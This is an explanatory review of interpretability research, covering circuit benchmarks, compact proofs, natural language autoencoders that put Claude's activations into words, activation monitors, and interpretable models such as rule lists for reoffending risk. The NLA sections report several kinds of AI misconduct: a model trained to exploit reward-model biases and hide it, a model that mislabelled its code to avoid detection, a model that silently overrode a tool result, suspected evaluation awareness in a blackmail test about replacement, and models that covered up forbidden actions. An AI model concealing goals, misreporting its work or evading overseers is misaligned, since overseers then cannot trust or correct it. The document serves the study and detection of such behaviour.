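Mueller and colleagues trained such a model on the Mary and John task and used each method to rank its connections by importance. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection from the planted circuit above one from outside it. Random rankings scored 0.44, close to the expected 0.5, and the best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection separately should give the exact effect of each, but it scored only 0.28, meaning it tended to rank planted connections below the others. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the low score. It can also miss connections that back each other up, since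 removing one changes nothing if the other is enough to produce the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a planted goal. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to poems followed by an extra verse about the poem. The model's features for these biases were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing the features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers knew which goal to look for, which made this easier than a real audit.

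The benchmark also tests claims about particular steps, such as whether a model carries the 1 when it adds. Researchers write the claim as a small program and make the same change in the program and the model. The program adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1, and gets 42. If it uses the carry from 30 + 47 instead, which is 0, it gets 32. If an internal state of the model holds the carry, copying that state from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 too.

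In Llama 3.1, the best method found a state that matched the program 65 per cent of the time. In Gemma 2, a smaller model, the results were no better than chance. These models may not carry at all (Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 showed no carrying), or they may store the carry in a form the methods cannot find. Results were much better for Mueller and colleagues' proposal that, in simple multiple-choice questions, models work out the position of the right option before they retrieve its letter. The best matches for that position ranged from 91 to 100 per cent across three models.

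Sparse autoencoders did poorly in this part of the benchmark. When researchers looked for the option's position in Gemma 2, autoencoder features scored 65 per cent, plain neurons 84 per cent, and a method trained to find that variable 93 per cent. But the benchmark tests only variables that someone has already thought of, and sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they may find new ones.

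*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements in a contest based on the benchmark, many of them from more flexible, non-linear methods. However, a flexible enough method might make a false claim seem to fit the model. One safeguard would be to run the same method on a model with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps.

### Proofs about very small models

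A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, whereas experiments usually cover only a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved how accurate each one was. Every model had a single layer and 8,320 weights, compared with 117 million weights in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the ordinary language models in MIB.

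The researchers worked out that the models attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They used this to write shorter proofs.

| Proof | Operations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's structure to check far fewer inputs | About 34 million | 95.31% |
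| Use the explanation to skip most of the remaining checks | About 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof that relies on a simplified description of the model has to assume, wherever it does so, that the parts left out do as much harm as possible. If the description captures nearly everything important, those parts can do little harm and the guarantee stays high. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantees were higher for models that fitted the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade any account of a model's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. A high guarantee indicates that the account is accurate, and a short proof indicates that it is simple.

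The proof establishes only the model's accuracy. Running the model on every input would establish the same thing without an explanation, so the test of an explanation is how much computation it saves.

The method is still far from working on a commercial model. According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is the many small errors with no known pattern. These may do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When the researchers simplified several of the model's tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. More layers would give the errors more chances to build up. The models they tested also had no MLPs, the parts that Anthropic's transcoders replace.

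### Several mechanisms can fit the same evidence

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits other theories equally well. Interpretability researchers often call this problem identifiability. In a forum comment, Lange describes two hypothetical models that both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. No test of their answers could tell them apart.

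Interventions can help, because the two methods produce different intermediate results, which researchers can look for and change. But Šekrst and Geld object that the same problem arises with the substitute model. Its makers judge it by how well it matches the original's outputs, and a different mechanism could also produce those outputs.

Ameisen and colleagues found a case like this in their own work. They had their research model complete "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" and drew graphs using two kinds of substitute model. One graph had a seven-step chain entirely of Copenhagen features. The other collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model works through the chain. Anthropic has since published a study of a toy model in which transcoders go wrong.

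The best reply is that researchers measure an intervention's effects in the original model, so a substitute with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that never appear. Šekrst and Geld accept this and treat the Dallas experiment as the best standard available. They add that it reduces the problem without removing it, because the features that the researchers changed still came from the substitute. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some of Haiku's internal activity determines which state's capital it names. It gives weaker support to the claim that the transcoder has divided Haiku's computation into the right parts.

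### Labels that fit by coincidence

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor", and the model chooses the masculine "el". In the example, researchers find a neuron that causes this choice and is active whenever the sentence is about a doctor. It looks as if the model assumes that doctors are men.

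But if every doctor in the examples the researchers studied was a man, and every man was a doctor, the neuron might instead represent "male", and using it to choose "el" would be appropriate. Switching it off would not show which reading is correct, because "el" would disappear in either case. To distinguish the two, the researchers need sentences about, for example, a female doctor or a male nurse.

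Real features raise the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations but failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous labelling mistakes even with addition, where they could check every possible sum. For example, they labelled a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They point out that labels for something as vague as refusal are probably worse.

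### The cost of checking

Human labour is harder to scale up than computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on one H100, a data-centre chip, would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion weights and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Someone then has to read the features, correct their labels and group them for each prompt, and no automatic grouping method the researchers tried was good enough. Šekrst and Geld contrast this manual work with commercial models that people use billions of times a day.

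One well-tested mechanism can be worth knowing about, even without a graph for every answer. The shortage of labour matters most when a search finds no problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that is important for safety, so such a result would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that this work could have practical use. Developers mostly judge models by their test scores, and a model can score well by relying on a shortcut that fails on new data. Developers who know the mechanism could spot the shortcut before it fails.

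They argue that, to serve that purpose, a claim about a model has to be verifiable, or "falsifiable" in their wording. It also has to be reproducible, so that other runs and slightly different data lead to the same finding, and predictive, so that people can use it to work out what will happen in cases nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three.

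| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which work through concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show where the model's attention goes | No | No | No |
| Probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, and they leave out attribution graphs. They are also rather broad, since the same method can produce both careful and careless claims. For example, a sparse autoencoder feature's label is only a suggestion if no experiment has tested it, but a claim about that feature can be strong if researchers correctly predict how changing it will affect the model on new inputs.

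Asking questions about each individual claim is therefore more useful. The answers for the Dallas experiment show how specific a good claim can be and where it is still limited.

| Question | Answer for the Dallas experiment |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model? | Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Later models need their own tests. |
| Which inputs? | One sentence about Dallas, with a matching sentence about Oakland to find the California features. |
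| What did the researchers predict? | That exchanging Texas for California would change the answer to Sacramento. They had already fixed the labels and groups. |
| What did they change? | They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, inside Haiku itself. |
| What was the baseline? | The unaltered model, which says "Austin". Activating random features just as strongly would be a stricter comparison. |
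| Who could repeat it? | On Haiku, only Anthropic or someone to whom it gives access to the model's internal states. On open models, anyone with the skills and the chips. |

Outside researchers have begun to use the method on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built their own versions, including free software that works on small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood, so the company could check the resulting graph against the known mechanism.

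## Can a model's internal activity be put into words that can be checked?

Much of the work in an experiment like the Dallas one is reading, naming and grouping features by hand. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips that stage by turning an activation directly into a few short passages of English. A second model then turns the passages back into numbers, which a computer compares with the original activation to score how much information the passages preserved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, after using it to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release. Anyone can read the passages, but they contain false statements at a substantial rate, and the score is a poor guide to which statements are false.

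### From numbers to text and back

Researchers build an NLA from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the *activation verbaliser*, receives a prompt to describe an activation. The researchers insert the activation into the prompt in place of the numbers that would normally represent one word. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the *activation reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the activation's list of numbers from these passages alone.

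Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of what that guess would produce. It doesn't follow that 70 per cent of the statements in the text are true.

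The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the researchers have the correct numbers to compare its output with. Nobody has correct text for the verbaliser to learn from, so the researchers train it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller.

Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both copies a *warm start*. They cut off pieces of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the activation contained. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the FVE to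 between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the paper.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. Training therefore also includes a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from what they were after the warm start. The writing still got steadily worse during training.

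### How a false sentence can score perfectly

Suppose the lender's model stored an applicant with an income of 40,000, no missed payments and a flagged postcode as the activation (4, 0, 1). A verbaliser might swap the last two numbers and write "income of 40,000, one missed payment". If the reconstructor had learned the same mistake, it would turn that text back into (4, 0, 1) and get a perfect score, even though the text was wrong about the applicant.

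The warm start makes such a complete swap unlikely, because both models begin by using words in their ordinary senses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so little of the information depended on the exact wording. But these tests might not catch the lender's verbaliser, because a reconstructor that misreads "missed payment" may misread "failed to pay on time" in the same way. To find the error, someone would have to compare the text with the applicant's record.

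Researchers can check an explanation against the text the model was reading if the explanation describes that text. On five tests where they knew what an activation should contain, the explanations became more informative as training went on, though on one test the gain was only from 83 to 86 per cent. Researchers have no such record of what the model is doing with the text, so they have to test explanations of that some other way.

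### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tended to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme.

To test this, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Opus's own activation at the line break. In about half the attempts, Opus ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

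The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made Opus more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula but nearly always gave an even one when it was included. Opus never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the resulting difference to the activation at a single token, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activation had less effect.

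This is better evidence, because the edit changed only how the explanation described the reward. But the behaviour is fragile. It depends on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They also tried a stricter version of the rhyme experiment, replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, they could use the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An NLA reads one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at a different layer.

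### Leads that other evidence confirmed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, Opus replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all of them, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before Opus used it, and hardly mentioned other languages.

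The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to detect small signs of a user's "real" language. The examples fit the behaviour closely, although only retraining without them could confirm that they caused it. The researchers had used the NLA's output to decide where to look, and they could then read the examples for themselves.

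In another case, a user gave Opus an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the NLA's explanations, Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the question and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

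The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The timing makes that a reasonable inference, but the graph supports only the account of where 491 came from.

### Themes are more reliable than details

NLA explanations often include confabulations. For the carrot couplet, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. To find out which statements deserve more trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each checkable statement with that text. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

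Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a text about Korean historical records, but also mentioned a chronicle that was not in the text. Most of the false statements were related to the subject. Statements that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, though the same verbaliser produces all the explanations and could repeat a mistake.

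The researchers then deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to show reliably whether any single statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant throughout training even as the FVE rose, so training for a higher FVE is not enough to make explanations more accurate.

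These results all concern statements about the input text, where an invented quotation is easy to catch because the reader has the text. The reader has nothing comparable to check an invented motive against, and nobody knows whether invented motives appear in NLA explanations more or less often than invented quotations.

### Does the model recognise a test?

Before releasing a model, developers test it in simulated emergencies. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, and the developers check whether it blackmails him. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write that they suspect a test, but others might recognise one without mentioning it. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's explanation of its internal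 activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model read the NLA's explanation of each token. They counted a conversation if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model 97 per cent of the time.

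Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that the explanations referred to a test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. They also did so in 16 per cent of conversations in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model did not write about being tested in any of them. The figure was under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

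Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected.

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model wrote nothing about a test. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
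- They changed the model's activations in a direction associated with being told that it was under test. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they pushed towards that direction and fell when they pushed away from it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

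Together these tests make it likely that the measure responds to something real. But the 26 per cent figure depends on how many tokens the researchers read, so it is not an estimate of how often Opus recognises a test. If flags fell on tokens independently, about 6 flags per 1,000 tokens would produce 26 per cent, and at that rate reading 10 tokens from each conversation would have given about 6 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing one evaluation or condition with another.

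It can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA's explanations indicated, partly because the suspicion took up only a few words of a long response, which a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

### An audit with a known answer

One way to get round the lack of ground truth is to use a model deliberately trained to behave in a known way. The researchers used the model from the previous section, whose developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models. Its training data included an invented Oxford University study that listed 52 such biases, among them a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The developers then trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

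An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why this model behaved strangely. It could talk to the model and, in some versions of the task, use other tools. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate. Agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder.

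In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of the response, and found in them a reference to known reward model biases. The NLA's training text did not include the invented study. But the researchers built the NLA from copies of the altered model, which had been trained on the study, so the NLA's weights already held that knowledge.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. They also didn't find significantly more of the model's odd habits. The NLA mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA that read a later one produced text about individual biases but not about reward models. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know in advance which layer to read. When the agents could search the part of the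 training data that contained the invented study, they often found it almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

### Asking about an activation

An NLA's verbaliser may not write about what the researcher wants to know. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers a specific question about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answers, for example because an earlier instruction set the model's topic.

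Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbaliser into an oracle with some further training of this kind. This oracle did better than one made directly from Opus 4.6. But a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the words that came before an activation, often worked about as well and used fewer resources.

Rewording a question slightly could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10 per cent. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When the researchers asked one about a request concerning electronic locks, it produced an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

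A question also hints at its answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle could plausibly guess "yes" from the question alone. An NLA that mentions Russian without any question is better evidence, so the researchers prefer NLAs when they don't yet know what they are looking for.

### Does the text explain the activation or only identify it?

Šekrst and Geld argue that an NLA's score rewards an explanation for identifying an activation, not for correctly describing what the activation does. Suppose an explanation says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half, in which case deleting the second half would not change the score. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, it earns credit for bringing the result closer to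 the original activation, whether or not it is true.

The researchers interpret the deletion results in the same way. False statements close to the subject mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, as expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. They deleted only statements about the input text, so the experiment did not test statements about what the model was doing.

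This criticism is right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat a good reconstruction as proof. Their tests with the faulty training data and the attribution graph are independent of the NLA and could have contradicted it. The edited explanations are less conclusive. Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment shows that the state affects Opus's choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers, and that the edit would have had the same effect in each case. Editing an irrelevant part of the explanation by a similar amount would be a stricter comparison than making a random change.

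They make a similar objection to the evaluation-awareness tests. Something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but it might represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark. One control group partly answers this objection, because the measure was also low for real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's safeguards, which can look a lot like safety tests. The objection is stronger for exams and coding problems. One explanation that counted as awareness described the text as consistent with the SWE-bench format, and a model could recognise that format without concluding that it was being tested. Conversations in which real users paste in old exam questions would make a good control group.

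Šekrst and Geld's most serious objection is to the advice to treat NLA explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other methods. They argue that this fails where people most want to use NLAs, because a commercial model suspected of hiding a goal has no planted answer to compare the explanation with. This slightly overstates the problem, since a hypothesis about a hidden goal usually predicts behaviour that an auditor can look for, although an auditor who cannot think of such a prediction has only the text of the explanation to go on.

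They propose a remedy that uses the paper's existing tools. An auditor would edit the sentence that describes what a state does and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the result does not change, the score gives that sentence no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the result does change, the auditor can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the sentence implies. They think a descriptive statement should pass this kind of intervention test before an auditor records it. However, the rhyme edit worked only about half the time, so one failed attempt would not show that a sentence was false. They also want NLA reports to list identifying and descriptive statements separately and to give the share of checkable statements that are false.

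### The paper and the announcement

Anthropic published the paper and the announcement on the same day, and they describe the same results with different degrees of confidence.

| Subject | Paper | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What an explanation contains | "plausible interpretations of model internals" | "Claude's thoughts" turned into text |
| A model that used a forbidden macro and labelled its code as having none | The explanations "suggest" that it was reasoning about a grader | They "revealed" that it was thinking about how to avoid detection |
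| Evaluation awareness | A measure "best read as a relative metric" | A sign that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of problems |

The model in the second row was Claude Mythos Preview, during training. The paper then describes the odd-number experiment, which tested the general idea on a different model and a toy task. The result gives some reason to think that models can reason about graders without writing it down, but it doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing in this case.

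The announcement also says that, unlike earlier tools, an NLA "does speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld object to this phrase and to the word "thoughts", and note that press reports soon described the method as revealing what AI models really think. They worry that a regulator who reads such reports will treat an explanation as testimony, or take the lack of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

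The difference is real but smaller than they suggest. The paper uses mental language too, including in its summary, which refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. The announcement warns that explanations can be wrong and that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text. It also says that Anthropic looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting a finding. These caveats come near the end, well after the claims about thoughts.

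### From audits to monitors

NLAs take a lot of compute to use at scale. The reinforcement learning for one open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to explain every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Methods that need less compute are also improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there.

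In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years, the team had mainly pursued a complete account of how models work by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

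One reason for Anthropic's change is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites similar findings by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

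Lindsey thinks these concerns make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. They can help catch problems that someone reading only the model's text might miss, but Anthropic does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

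## Do models built to be interpretable need no separate explanation?

Attribution graphs and NLAs start from a finished model and try to recover how it works. Rudin argues that when a decision can damage people's health or take away their freedom, developers should instead build a model that people can read. The argument is strong for tabular data, such as court records or patients' measurements. For images and language, developers have so far made only parts of a model readable. Even a fully readable model needs some outside checks, because reading it does not show what its inputs stand in for.

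Rudin's argument has four steps:

1. A complete and correct explanation of a model would be the model itself, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.
2. People who receive an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones, so they cannot trust it or the model behind it.
3. When the data are facts with a clear meaning, such as age or income, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
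4. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

An explanation that matched a whole model exactly could replace the model. But a partial explanation, such as the lender's statement about a higher income, can also be exactly true, and someone can test it. The danger comes mainly from untested explanations.

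Rudin's best example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple linear model to imitate COMPAS. The imitation depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and it may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An imitation can reproduce nearly every prediction and still rely on different inputs, so Rudin would call it a summary of the predictions and not an explanation. COMPAS may still be unfair, but ProPublica's model could not show which inputs COMPAS used, and the formula is a trade secret.

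### Three rules instead of 130 answers

COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If the people who enter them get 1 per cent of the answers wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). Rudin compares it with a model short enough to print in full:

| | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | aged 18 to 20 and male | arrest within two years |
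| Otherwise, if | aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences | arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, if | more than three earlier offences | arrest within two years |
| Otherwise | | no arrest |

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

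If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 per cent of the cases to be worth adding. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

According to Rudin, the three rules and COMPAS are equally accurate on the Broward County data and have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. That doesn't show that either is accurate enough to help decide who goes free. But anyone who reads the rules can see what is wrong with them, such as that they predict a 20-year-old man with a clean record will be arrested, then reverse the prediction when he turns 21. A judge can also see that the rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

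The comparison is weaker evidence about complicated models than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if its owner published it. In ISO/IEC's terms, it is a closed box, not an opaque one. In two more relevant studies that Rudin cites, standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

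### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. On well-prepared tables of meaningful facts, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen. Trying again after these discoveries brought larger gains, and the most accurate models in the end were short.

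This is one researcher's experience, so it is better evidence that interpretable models often match black boxes in accuracy than that they always do. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but had not come across one. One of Rudin's policy proposals would settle the question case by case by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box wherever an interpretable model does equally well.

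Building an interpretable model takes extra work. Finding the best short model is a hard computing problem, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what counts as readable. The commercial incentive is also weak, because a company that charges for each prediction has little to sell if three lines of text do the same job.

### When adding up stops being an explanation

An additive model, like the lender's formula, gives each input its own contribution and adds them together. Rudin gives an example that predicts arrest within three years of release. Four facts about age and earlier arrests are worth a point each, and being 40 or older takes a point off. The total s gives the risk:

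risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

Someone released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73 per cent.

Merry and colleagues propose a test for whether people can still follow such a model as it gets larger. A model is inherently explainable if someone can give a verified statement of what each part does, and another for each way the parts combine, until the statements cover the whole model. A model that fails the test may still be explainable.

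Merry and colleagues applied it to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke over five years. PREDICT uses 12 facts about the patient. They wrote one statement for each fact, four about how related facts combine, and one about the whole model. For example, one statement is that each extra year of age raises the risk by 7 to 8 per cent, and the evidence for it is the model's own coefficient. PREDICT adds the effects on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply, and ten extra years roughly double the risk. The effect of age also varies with diabetes and blood pressure, which a list that gave age a single score would not show.

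The three rules for reoffending would pass as well, as long as the explanation makes clear that they apply in order. A weighted sum of 10,000 inputs probably would not. Each weight is clear by itself, but "all 10,000 contributions add up" doesn't explain why the model made a prediction. Merry and colleagues think such a model could still pass if its inputs fell into meaningful groups. Rule lists can also be too long, since older methods might produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The type of model therefore doesn't determine whether it is interpretable.

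In their view, ordinary neural networks fail because nothing marks where one meaningful part ends and the next begins. Even a toy network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output has 336 connections, and so about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to examine. Nobody could check every set, but a cleverer search might still work, and researchers who look for circuits in language models don't check every set either.

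### Naming the signs before the diagnosis

Photographs have no ready-made features such as age or income, and a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. *Concept bottleneck models* therefore first predict concepts that people have named, then predict the answer from those concepts. *CoPA* (Dong, Lin and Yang, 2025) presents one for photographs of skin. It predicts signs that dermatologists use, such as whether the pigment network is typical and whether there is a blue-whitish veil, and combines them into a diagnosis. A doctor who disagrees about the veil can change that prediction and see whether the diagnosis changes.

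On a set of 827 moles and melanomas, the model got 77.1 per cent of the signs and 86.0 per cent of the diagnoses right. Dong and colleagues compared it only with other models that use concepts, so these figures do not show how much using concepts reduces accuracy. In the first stage, nobody can read how the network gets from the pixels to a sign such as the veil.

Dong and colleagues changed some of the signs by hand to check that they matter. Correcting two wrong signs raised the accuracy of the diagnoses to 87.1 per cent, and making two correct signs wrong lowered it to 82.8. They conclude that the model relies heavily on the concepts. But they tested it on only about 124 images, so even the larger change is a net loss of about four correct diagnoses. The model's design also already guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the concept scores. It is harder to establish whether those scores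 mean what their names suggest.

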